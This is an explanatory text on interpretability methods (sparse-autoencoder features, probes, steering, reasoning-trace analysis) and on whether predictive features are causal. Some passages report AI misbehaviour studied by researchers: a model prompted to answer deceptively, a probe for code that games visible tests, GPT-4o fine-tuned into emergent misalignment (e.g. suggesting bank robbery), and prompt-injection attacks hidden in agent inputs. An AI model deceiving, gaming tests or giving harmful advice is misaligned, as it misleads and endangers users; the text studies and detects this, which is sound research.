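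Researchers usually name an SAE feature by looking at the text on which it is most active, but the name may not describe what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in this way. Amplifying them produced a contemplative style of writing in one model and a collective "we" in another.

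### How information can be present but unused

Suppose that a small network judges whether a film review is positive. One of its layers computes two numbers, $h_1$ for words of praise and $h_2$ for exclamation marks, and the next layer computes the output as $3h_1 + 0h_2$. If enthusiastic reviewers use more exclamation marks, a probe that reads $h_2$ will predict the output well. But changing $h_2$ will never change the output:

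> text of the review → words of praise ($h_1$) → output
>
> text of the review → exclamation marks ($h_2$)

The text is the common cause here, as air pressure is for the barometer and the storm. In a real network, the information is spread across many numbers, but the principle is similar. If the next step computes $u \cdot h$ from the activations $h$, then moving $h$ by $\delta$ along a direction $v$ changes the result by $\delta\,(u \cdot v)$. This change is zero whenever $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, however much information lies along $v$.

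A probe might be able to read a property that the network doesn't use, for several reasons. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models. The probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property, such as how common a word is rather than whether it is a noun. A flexible enough probe can also compute the property itself, and researchers use control tasks to check for this.

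*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A probe trained on the final layer's activations to find the right answer succeeded 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The right answer could therefore usually be read from the activations just before the model produced its output, even though the model answered incorrectly.

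### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, gave an early demonstration that an accurate probe need not read anything that a model uses. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words missing from a sentence. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
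3. Check whether the model has become worse at predicting words.

Removing any directions could damage the model, so the team also removed the same number of random directions as a negative control. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why its initial accuracy was 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common answer) | Word prediction after removing random directions | Word prediction after removing the property |
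|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 90% | 62% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

Part of speech and phrase boundaries were both easy to read, but removing part of speech made the predictions much worse. Removing phrase boundaries improved them by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

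The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information, but removing it meant removing 738 of the 768 available directions. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

The team tested six properties and found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and that property's importance for predicting words. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information later.

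Whether a model uses information can also depend on the layer. When the team hid the words from BERT and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removing them from the middle layers hurt its predictions most, though only modestly. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and then carry the information forward without using it again.

An unchanged output is not conclusive either, because the method removes only information that a linear probe can read, and a model can compensate for the loss.

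### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to investigate which parts of a probe's direction matter. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors and prompted it to answer deceptively. It replied "True" or "False". A probe developed by other researchers separated the true statements from the false ones using layer 20 activations, with an AUC of 0.98.

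The team described these activations with an SAE that had 16,384 features, and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the alignment between a feature's direction and the probe's direction, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The other used the sensitivity of the model's answer to the feature:

$$A_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|, \qquad M = \text{score for "True"} - \text{score for "False"}$$

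The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for shorter and longer lists. This is still far more than chance, which would put less than one feature on both lists of 100.

The researchers then ablated three groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activations. Removing the features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers when the group had 16 features and 27% when it had 54. Removing a group that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still gave valid answers throughout, so a general breakdown did not cause the flips.

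Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. A feature can therefore have a large effect on a probe but very little effect on the model the probe is reading.

This comparison favours the shared features, because the team had selected them partly for their effect on the same answers. When they ranked the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. But selection by sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because the features that ranked highest on sensitivity alone did poorly. Here are the results for groups of 16 features:

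| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's actual readings | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

One reason for this pattern is that neither ranking takes account of how active a feature is. For small changes, the effect of removing a feature is roughly

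$$\Delta M \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}$$

If $f_i$ is almost always zero, removing the feature has almost no effect, even if the answer would be very sensitive to it. The most successful group came from a method that combined a feature's alignment with its activity and used no information about the model's answers.

These results make the paper's title somewhat misleading. When the team removed the probe's whole direction from the activations, 18% of the answers flipped, so that direction does affect the model's answers. But the team could not identify the important SAE features from the direction alone.

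Removing the features also made the answers less accurate. In a test of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The proportion of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so about 74 of the 90 changes were from right to wrong. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them biases the model towards "False".

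However, the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were many more "True" answers to flip. 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones, so there is a bias, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw counts.

Most of this evidence comes from one model, one layer and one SAE. The team also tried the method on a probe for a kind of cheating, where code passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's signal, so removing SAE features barely affected the probe's readings of the original activations. Researchers need to check that an SAE has captured the information they are studying before they draw conclusions from it.

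*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares how strongly SAE features predict a model's answers with how much they affect them. The researchers chose features with large coefficients for predicting the probability of an answer, then steered each one by a small amount. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering. They also had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, so amplifying a feature that predicted an answer often made that answer less likely. A feature attribution score did much better, matching the sign of the effect for at least 379 of 380 pairs in tests with stronger steering.

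### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Researchers often search for features by contrast. To find a reasoning feature, for example, they compare text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and pick the SAE features whose activity differs most. But text that contains reasoning tends to contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to those words would pass this test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how often this happens.

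They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they compared passages of reasoning with general web text and selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in activity. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, then inserted a few of them into the web text. This alone significantly raised the activity of between 45% and 90% of the selected features.

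That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result. In the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the candidate reasoning features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, so many of them respond strongly to a few words.

The team used another language model to look for counterexamples for 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. The model proposed what each feature might be detecting, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning, trying to keep their meaning while making the feature inactive. It could revise failed attempts for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break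 down".

Ma and colleagues call their definition of a reasoning feature "intentionally strict". The feature must be active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to text that merely contains the vocabulary of reasoning, and it must stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style. A feature that tracked only algebra written in the usual notation would fail, even if the model used it to solve equations. The finding that none of the 248 features met the definition would be more informative alongside the pass rate for features whose meaning is well established, since a persistent search might find counterexamples to almost any feature. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features at once.

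They also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour simple cues. Suppose that the activations on a passage of reasoning are

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is always present, such as the word "wait". The term $g$ represents everything that varies between passages, spread randomly across $k-1$ other directions. It has an average squared length of 1. The SAE has a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of feature activity. If its dictionary contains exactly these $k$ perpendicular directions, the best solution reduces the size of every feature's activity by $\lambda/2$ and sets any activity smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

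Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's activity falls from 1 to 0.8, and it keeps 64% of its squared strength. With 100 other directions, the typical activity along each is only 0.1, so most of them disappear. The theorem limits the expected squared strength that survives in all of these directions together:

$$E\left[\text{surviving squared strength}\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

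where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With 100 directions, $u = 2$ and at most 5.4% survives. With 400 directions, $u = 4$ and less than 0.01% survives. The penalty removes the varied part of the signal because it is spread thinly, even though in total it was as strong as the cue.

Real SAEs learn their own dictionaries, which could include directions that summarise common kinds of reasoning. The theorem therefore explains how SAEs could favour cues, but doesn't establish that this is why the candidates failed.

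Most of these experiments test when a feature is active, not what it does. The team ran only a small test of what features do, amplifying three of them in one model. Their abstract describes the changes as minimal, but accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 38% to 14% with one feature and to 20% with another. A strong enough push in an unrelated direction can also disrupt a model, so these drops aren't good evidence that the features carry out reasoning, though they aren't evidence that the features do nothing either.

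### Features that promote "Yes"

A feature can even push directly towards an answer without explaining why the model gives it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that add a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Gemma3-27B partway through its layers. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought. In the main tests, the model said it did in about 40% of trials with an injection and none without one.

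To find out how this works, the researchers used a transcoder, which is related to an SAE, to divide the computation in later layers into features. They scored each feature by how strongly it pushed the output towards "Yes" rather than "No", taking its activity into account. They then reset the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" to the values they would have had without the injection. This did not meaningfully change how often the model reported an injected thought.

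Resetting the 200 features that most promoted "No" cut the rate at which the model reported an injected thought from 39.5% to 10.1%. These features are normally active and make "No" the default answer. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the "No" features and allow the model to answer "Yes". Resetting the "No" features restores the default. When the researchers instead copied the suppressed values into trials without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25% of those trials.

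Several of the features that promoted "Yes" respond to interjections and other emphatic phrases in informal writing. They may have been about as active without an injection as with one, in which case resetting them would change little. The experiment therefore shows only that they do not explain the difference an injection makes, and they could still influence an answer.

### Controlling antibody genes

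Language models can also generate proteins, writing one amino acid at a time instead of one word. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that generates antibodies. Part of every human antibody comes from one of six heavy J genes, and the team looked for features that identify the most common one, IGHJ4.

In the model's final layer, the best feature from a standard SAE identified antibodies that use the IGHJ4 gene with an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of the feature's positive predictions that are correct with the share of IGHJ4 antibodies it detects. Labelling every antibody as IGHJ4 would score 0.51. But when the team amplified this feature and the next two best, the model did not reliably generate more antibodies with the gene.

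The amino acids on which the features were active help explain why. Two of the three features responded to amino acids that all six genes share, but only after a sequence typical of IGHJ4. They were good indicators that the model had already generated part of the gene, but amplifying them wouldn't necessarily make it generate that gene. The third responded to a single amino acid that only IGHJ4 has at that position. Haque and colleagues suggest that each feature captures only part of the gene's identity, so amplifying one without the others is not enough.

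They had more success with an *ordered* SAE, whose training encourages its earliest features to capture broad patterns and its later ones to capture details. Amplifying one feature that predicted IGHJ4 steadily increased the proportion of generated antibodies with the gene (a correlation of 0.94 with steering strength), and amplifying another that predicted the gene's absence reduced it (−0.98). The steered sequences still looked like antibodies, and similar experiments with a different J gene worked in two other models.

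The ordered features were harder to interpret because they were active across much more of the sequence. The ordering may not be what made them easier to steer, because the team also gave the ordered SAE a smaller dictionary and fewer training sequences. But the contrast shows that how well a feature matches a biological concept is a poor guide to whether it can control what the model generates.

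### A persona feature that changes behaviour

Predictive features inside a model can also strongly control its behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes one such feature, found in a study at OpenAI. The researchers trained the language model GPT-4o further on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

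The team searched for the cause in four steps:

1. Use an SAE to compare the activations of the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal the problem.
2. Out of 2.1 million features, select the 1,000 whose activity increased most after the retraining.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep the 10 that most strongly produce harmful answers without making the model incoherent.
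4. Look at the text that activates the remaining features to work out what they represent.

The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the team examined. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models give fewer of them.

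The first two steps used only association, so the 1,000 candidates could all have been by-products of the retraining. Steering provided the evidence that the features affect behaviour. Because the team chose the final 10 features for their effects on the original model, those effects may look somewhat larger than they would in a fresh test. The results from suppressing the features in the retrained models are more convincing, because those are the models whose behaviour needed explaining.

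Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

The toxic persona feature is only part of the mechanism. Amplifying it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas amplifying a feature related to sarcasm did. Models retrained on different kinds of bad advice also differed in which features were active and how they behaved badly. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones that make such advice more likely.

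The feature was also useful as an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad examples in the training data, the feature's activity rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data. The ordinary tests found no harmful answers until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code.

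## Features that predict how a language model's output will turn out

The text a model writes can also contain predictive features, and researchers can find them without access to the model's activations. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at great length. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*, and each piece of it a *trace*. One thing they want to predict is whether the final answer will be correct.

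If some feature of a trace helps produce correct answers, developers could improve a model by changing that feature. Length is an obvious candidate. Some researchers had raised accuracy by inserting the word "wait" when a model was about to stop, which made it write more and recheck its work. Others had found that shorter traces more often led to correct answers. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve this disagreement by comparing three features in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*

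### Length, review and failed steps

- *Length* is the number of characters in the trace.
- *Review ratio* is the share of those characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work instead of moving forward. A language model labelled the passages and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time.
- *Failed-step fraction* is the share of reasoning steps that belong to abandoned attempts.

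To measure the failed-step fraction, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the failed ones, meaning those in abandoned attempts. A trace with 16 steps, 4 of them failed, has a failed-step fraction of 0.25. A trace can have no failed steps and still reach a wrong answer, because a mistaken step counts as failed only if it is part of an abandoned attempt.

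The team tested ten models on 300 competition mathematics problems from the HARP collection and on 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered every question 16 times, which allows long and short traces to be compared on the same question. This matters because difficulty is a common cause of longer traces and wrong answers, so length would predict errors across a mixed set of questions even if it had no effect on the answer to any of them.

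Feng and colleagues removed the effect of difficulty by comparing traces only with others for the same question. If trace $j$ on question $i$ has the feature value $m_{ij}$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they computed

$$\tilde m_{ij} = m_{ij} - \bar m_i, \qquad \tilde y_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar y_i$$

where the bars are averages over the 16 traces, and then correlated $\tilde m$ with $\tilde y$. On a question that a model gets right 12 times out of 16, for example, each correct trace scores +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75.

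For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often correct. Claude 3.7 was an exception in mathematics, where traces with more review were more often correct. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor. Traces with a lower fraction were more often correct for all ten models, in both mathematics and science.

This is good evidence that the failed-step fraction is predictive, and not just as a sign of a hard question. But traces for the same question still differ from each other in many ways. An early mistake, for example, could lead a model into dead ends and also spoil its answer:

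> early mistake → abandoned attempts
>
> early mistake → wrong answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, studied one small model's reasoning traces on puzzles, where a program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones and whether an abandoned attempt could still have succeeded. Among traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle, the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when a trace contained a step that did not follow from earlier ones, but only 1.07 times as high when the model had abandoned an attempt that could have succeeded.

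This fits the idea that mistakes make the output worse and abandoned attempts merely accompany them, but it doesn't test that idea directly. Li and colleagues counted only the attempts that could have succeeded, whereas the failed-step fraction includes dead ends that the model was right to leave. Human reviewers also confirmed only 32% of the steps labeled as giving up too early, and labeling errors like these tend to hide a real association.

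Length is a less dependable predictor. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long traces predict failure in DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, but hardly at all in one of the Qwen3 models. The analysis grouped traces from different problems by length, so part of the pattern in DeepSeek R1 may reflect problem difficulty.

### Choosing among finished answers

Because correlations don't establish causes, Feng and colleagues ran two further tests that they describe as causal. In one, each model answered every problem 64 times, and the team kept the answer whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points compared with picking an answer at random. Choosing by length or review ratio usually helped less.

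They argue that this is an intervention because it changes the rule for selecting an answer while the 64 candidates stay the same. It does intervene on the rule, and it shows that adopting the rule improves the submitted answers. But it doesn't change the failed-step fraction of any trace, so it can't show what effect changing that fraction would have.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and five of the traces have few failed steps. Four of those five are correct, compared with two of the other five. Picking a trace at random gives a 60% chance of a correct answer, and picking from the first group raises it to 80%. This gain depends only on the association between failed steps and wrong answers, so it is the same whether failed steps cause wrong answers or an early mistake causes both.

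The failed-step fraction is an impressive predictor. Claude 3.7 measured it without seeing the correct answers and was the weakest of the models at these mathematics problems, yet its measurements improved every model's accuracy.

Selection can also fail badly. On 180 of the harder HARP problems, choosing the shortest trace from a Qwen model, or the one with the least review, reduced accuracy to 0. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included these problems. Whatever the reason, picking the most extreme of 64 traces works only if the association holds at the extreme, which a correlation across ordinary traces doesn't guarantee.

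### Deleting failed branches

The other test does intervene on traces. The team took 80 traces in which DeepSeek R1 had reached a wrong answer and 160 from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In each trace they located a failed branch, meaning an abandoned attempt from its first step to its last, and prepared three versions of the text:

1. everything up to the end of the failed branch
2. everything up to its beginning, so that the branch is gone
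3. the same as version 2, plus a short summary of the branch

The model then continued from each version eight times. The team did this for both the first and the last failed branch in each trace. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
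| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has stopped pursuing them.

But they used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting part of a trace should help even if the deleted part is no worse than typical reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. By the middle of a trace, it is equally likely to have taken a good approach, which succeeds 80% of the time, or a bad one, which succeeds 20% of the time. Across all traces, continuing from the middle succeeds 50% of the time, as often as starting again.

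Four-fifths of the traces that ended wrongly took the bad approach, so continuing from the middle succeeds 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of the time. Deleting the first half and starting again raises the success rate to 50%, a gain of 18 points, even though none of these traces contains an abandoned attempt.

More generally, let $p_t$ be the chance of a correct answer when a model continues from the first $t$ characters of a trace, and let $p_0$ be its chance from the start. If the continuations use the same random sampling as the original traces, then for a single question

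$$E[p_t \mid \text{wrong answer}] = \frac{p_0 - E[p_t^2]}{1 - p_0}$$

where the expectation on the right covers all traces, right and wrong. As $t$ grows, $E[p_t^2]$ rises from $p_0^2$ to $p_0$, so the whole expression falls from $p_0$ to zero. The more of a failed trace one keeps, the lower the accuracy, whatever the text contains. (In the example, $E[p_t^2]$ is 0.34, which gives 32%.)

Some of the gain in the table probably comes from this effect, though the experiment can't show how much. The effect may not explain the whole gain. For GPT-OSS 120B, adding a short summary of the first failed branch removed most of the benefit of deleting it, which suggests that the branch's content mattered as well as the amount of text deleted.

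Feng and colleagues did not run two controls that would help. One is to delete passages of the same length, but without a failed branch, from similar places in the same traces. The other is to delete failed branches from traces chosen without regard to their final answers. If the branches do harm, deleting them should raise accuracy in these traces too, but if the gain comes only from starting with traces that ended in wrong answers, it should disappear.

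After a branch is deleted, the model may also make the same attempt again when it continues. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) addresses this by generating many continuations and measuring a step's effect only when its content is fully absent.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Contextual Drag* that failed attempts can do harm. They tested 11 models on questions with and without one or two incorrect solutions in the prompt. The incorrect solutions lowered accuracy on mathematics by around 10–20% for most of the open models, but the effect varied widely. On a set of AIME 2024 problems, one incorrect solution cut the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS 20B from 52% to 18% but made almost no difference to GPT-5. Correct solutions generally helped, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop in accuracy.

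Accuracy still dropped when the prompt included a statement that the solution was wrong. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to a model continuing after it has rejected a branch. But Cheng and colleagues used complete wrong solutions, which may be more misleading than a few abandoned steps. Failed branches therefore plausibly cause some errors, but nobody has yet shown how much of the failed-step fraction's predictive power comes from this effect.

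### Explaining failures from a transcript

Similar problems arise with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software. Researchers often explain an agent's failure by reading the record of the finished run and labelling what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a label cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that accompanied it. For example, one well-known labelling scheme includes failures to check work, but its creators reported that these were also frequent in successful runs.

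Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a safety test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The 84.9% figure therefore reflects the test's design and isn't evidence that agents are more easily fooled by one source than another.

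They recommend saving the state of a run partway through, changing only the history that the agent sees, and then letting the run continue. One of their proposed controls is a placebo that replaces the history with harmless text of the same length. This could also help separate the effect of a failed branch's content from the effect of its length.

### Corrupting a single step

Instead of removing something bad from a wrong trace, researchers can put something bad into a correct one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took 7,691 correct answers from the small model Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with at least three steps of reasoning. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They sorted the 21,238 results into three groups:

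- *bypass*, where the model reaches the right answer without reacting to the error
- *self-correction*, where it notices the error and recovers
- *error propagation*, where it ends up with a wrong answer

| Test | Accuracy before corruption | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice exams | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
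| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On easy problems, a written step often had little influence on the answer. The model could write a wrong number in a line of arithmetic and still answer correctly. On harder problems, the model was much more likely to give a wrong answer after such an error. A feature of the written reasoning could therefore predict success on easy problems while contributing almost nothing to it.

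The mathematics problems had corrupted numbers, whereas the other two tests had misleading statements, so the type of corruption might explain the differences. To check, Jia and Mu put misleading statements into the school mathematics problems, and only 6.5% of the statements led to wrong answers. When they changed numbers in a difficult arithmetic task, 64.5% of the changes led to wrong answers. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation.

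The type of corruption matters, although that percentage makes it seem irrelevant. In the difficult arithmetic task, misleading statements led to errors only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than changed numbers. A corrupted step seems to matter most when the model needs the changed part.

The boundary between bypass and self-correction is also unreliable, because it moved a lot when Jia and Mu reworded the instructions for the language model that labelled the results. Error propagation is a more reliable category. Two people who independently labelled 500 results agreed on it every time, although they found less of it in the hard puzzles than the original labels had. In a small random sample, they put its rate at 0% in school mathematics, 15% in the exams and 24% in the hard puzzles, which is a less steep rise than in the original labels.

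This design has the opposite bias from Feng and colleagues' design. Every trace originally led to a correct answer, so a change could only make the result worse. The model always chose its most probable next token, so it would have repeated its correct answer if nothing had changed. But even a harmless change of wording could lead it to a different continuation, and this may happen more often on difficult problems, where its correct answers are less secure. Jia and Mu report no control with harmless edits. They did find that the wrong continuations reused more words from the corrupted step, which suggests that its content had some effect.

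Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), nine models continued from edited versions of their own correct traces. They usually recovered, even from false statements, but paraphrasing the reasoning so far made them less accurate. It also removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues believe help models correct themselves.

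Given this result, the negative correlation between review and accuracy may arise because a model checks more when its reasoning is going badly, much as doctors order blood tests at 4 am because they are worried about a patient. Review could then predict wrong answers while preventing some of them. A paraphrase changes many things besides doubt, so the experiment doesn't prove this, but it is a good reason not to train a model to check its work less.

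Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations which of the three outcomes would occur. With their first set of labels, the best probe was 99.9% accurate. Those labels depended partly on keywords that also appeared in some of the corrupted steps, so the probe could do well by recognising the type of corruption. With better labels, its accuracy fell to 75%. Steering along a single direction from a probe had no clear effect on the model's behaviour, and a stronger method using eight directions changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

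### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering often fails, either because it is too weak and has no effect or because it is so strong that the model writes nonsense. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict the outcome from the first few tokens. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, using 150 concepts such as "response with emojis". Another language model labelled each response as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly.

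For each response, Fan and colleagues compared the activations with and without steering, up to the sixth token. They gave the program the steering strength and measurements such as how far the activations had moved and how closely that movement followed the steering direction. For the more predictable of two steering methods, the program's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 for concepts it had seen in training and 0.7 for new ones. A search that used the program found a working strength almost as often as an exhaustive search did, and the model generated only about 11% as many tokens.

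The program consists of decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by the value of a feature. A feature's importance score is the total improvement in fit from all the splits that use it. The first two tokens received over 75% of the importance, and most of the rest of the pattern depended on how well the activations aligned with the steering direction. Fan and colleagues call the direction of this movement "the primary determinant of the steering outcome".

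The scores don't support that wording. Like other feature attributions, they describe how the program makes its predictions, and the program may rely on only one of two tokens that carry the same information. Steering was active throughout each response, so a high score for the early tokens doesn't show that those tokens determine the outcome.

The strength of the steering is a telling case. It is the one feature that the researchers set directly, and increasing it plainly changed the outcomes, from too weak to successful to too strong. Yet it got only a small share of the total importance. One reason is arithmetical, since strength is a single feature and the others appear many times, once for each token and layer. When Fan and colleagues averaged the scores instead of adding them up, strength became more important. Another likely reason is that strength affects the activations, so the program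 can learn about it from them:

> steering strength → activations at the first tokens → prediction

Retraining the program on separate groups of features shows how little the importance scores reveal about which features it needs. These are the F1 scores for one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B:

| Features used | Concepts seen in training | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| How steering moved the activations | 0.74 | 0.72 |
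| How those movements changed between tokens | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Only the strength and the length of the steering vector | 0.78 | 0.64 |

For familiar concepts, two numeric settings known before the model wrote anything predicted the outcome almost as well as the full set of features. For new concepts, the activations were clearly better predictors, so they contain information that the settings do not.

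It is not yet known whether the alignment of the early activations helps determine the outcome. To test this, an experimenter could start steering at the third token instead of the first, or change the alignment while holding the strength fixed. If steering worked just as well in both cases, the early activations would still be useful for predicting the outcome, but they would not determine it.

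## How much a predictive feature should raise belief in a mechanism

When a feature predicts an outcome, that is some evidence that the feature helps produce it. The evidence is weaker the more often features outside the mechanism predict the same outcome. Venet and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that people live longer in countries with more televisions per household. Televisions, energy use and education all increase with national wealth, so any of them would probably predict life expectancy. Learning that televisions predict it should therefore barely change anyone's view of what keeps people healthy.

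### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a feature is part of the mechanism, and $E$ the finding that it predicts the target. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The left side is the odds that the feature is part of the mechanism once we know that it predicts, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before we knew. (A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.) The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of this finding if the feature is part of the mechanism, divided by its probability if the feature is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

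The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the study's *power*, the chance that it would detect a feature that is part of the mechanism. Power can't exceed 1, so if a share $q$ of the features outside the mechanism also predict the target, the ratio is at most $1/q$.

In the Dutch breast cancer data, 26% of single genes predicted survival, so the ratio for a single gene is at most 1/0.26, or about 3.8. Someone who started 1% confident that a gene was part of the mechanism would move to odds of 3.8 to 99, or a probability of 3.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other results, and for someone who started at 30%, perhaps because of experiments in mice.

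| Result | Random genes or sets that achieve it | Highest possible ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single gene predicts survival | 26% | 3.8 | 3.7% | 62% |
| A set of over 100 genes predicts survival | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 32% |
| A gene set predicts survival at p < 0.00001 | 30% | 3.3 | 3.3% | 59% |
| A gene set beats 95% of random sets of its size | 5% | 20 | 17% | 90% |

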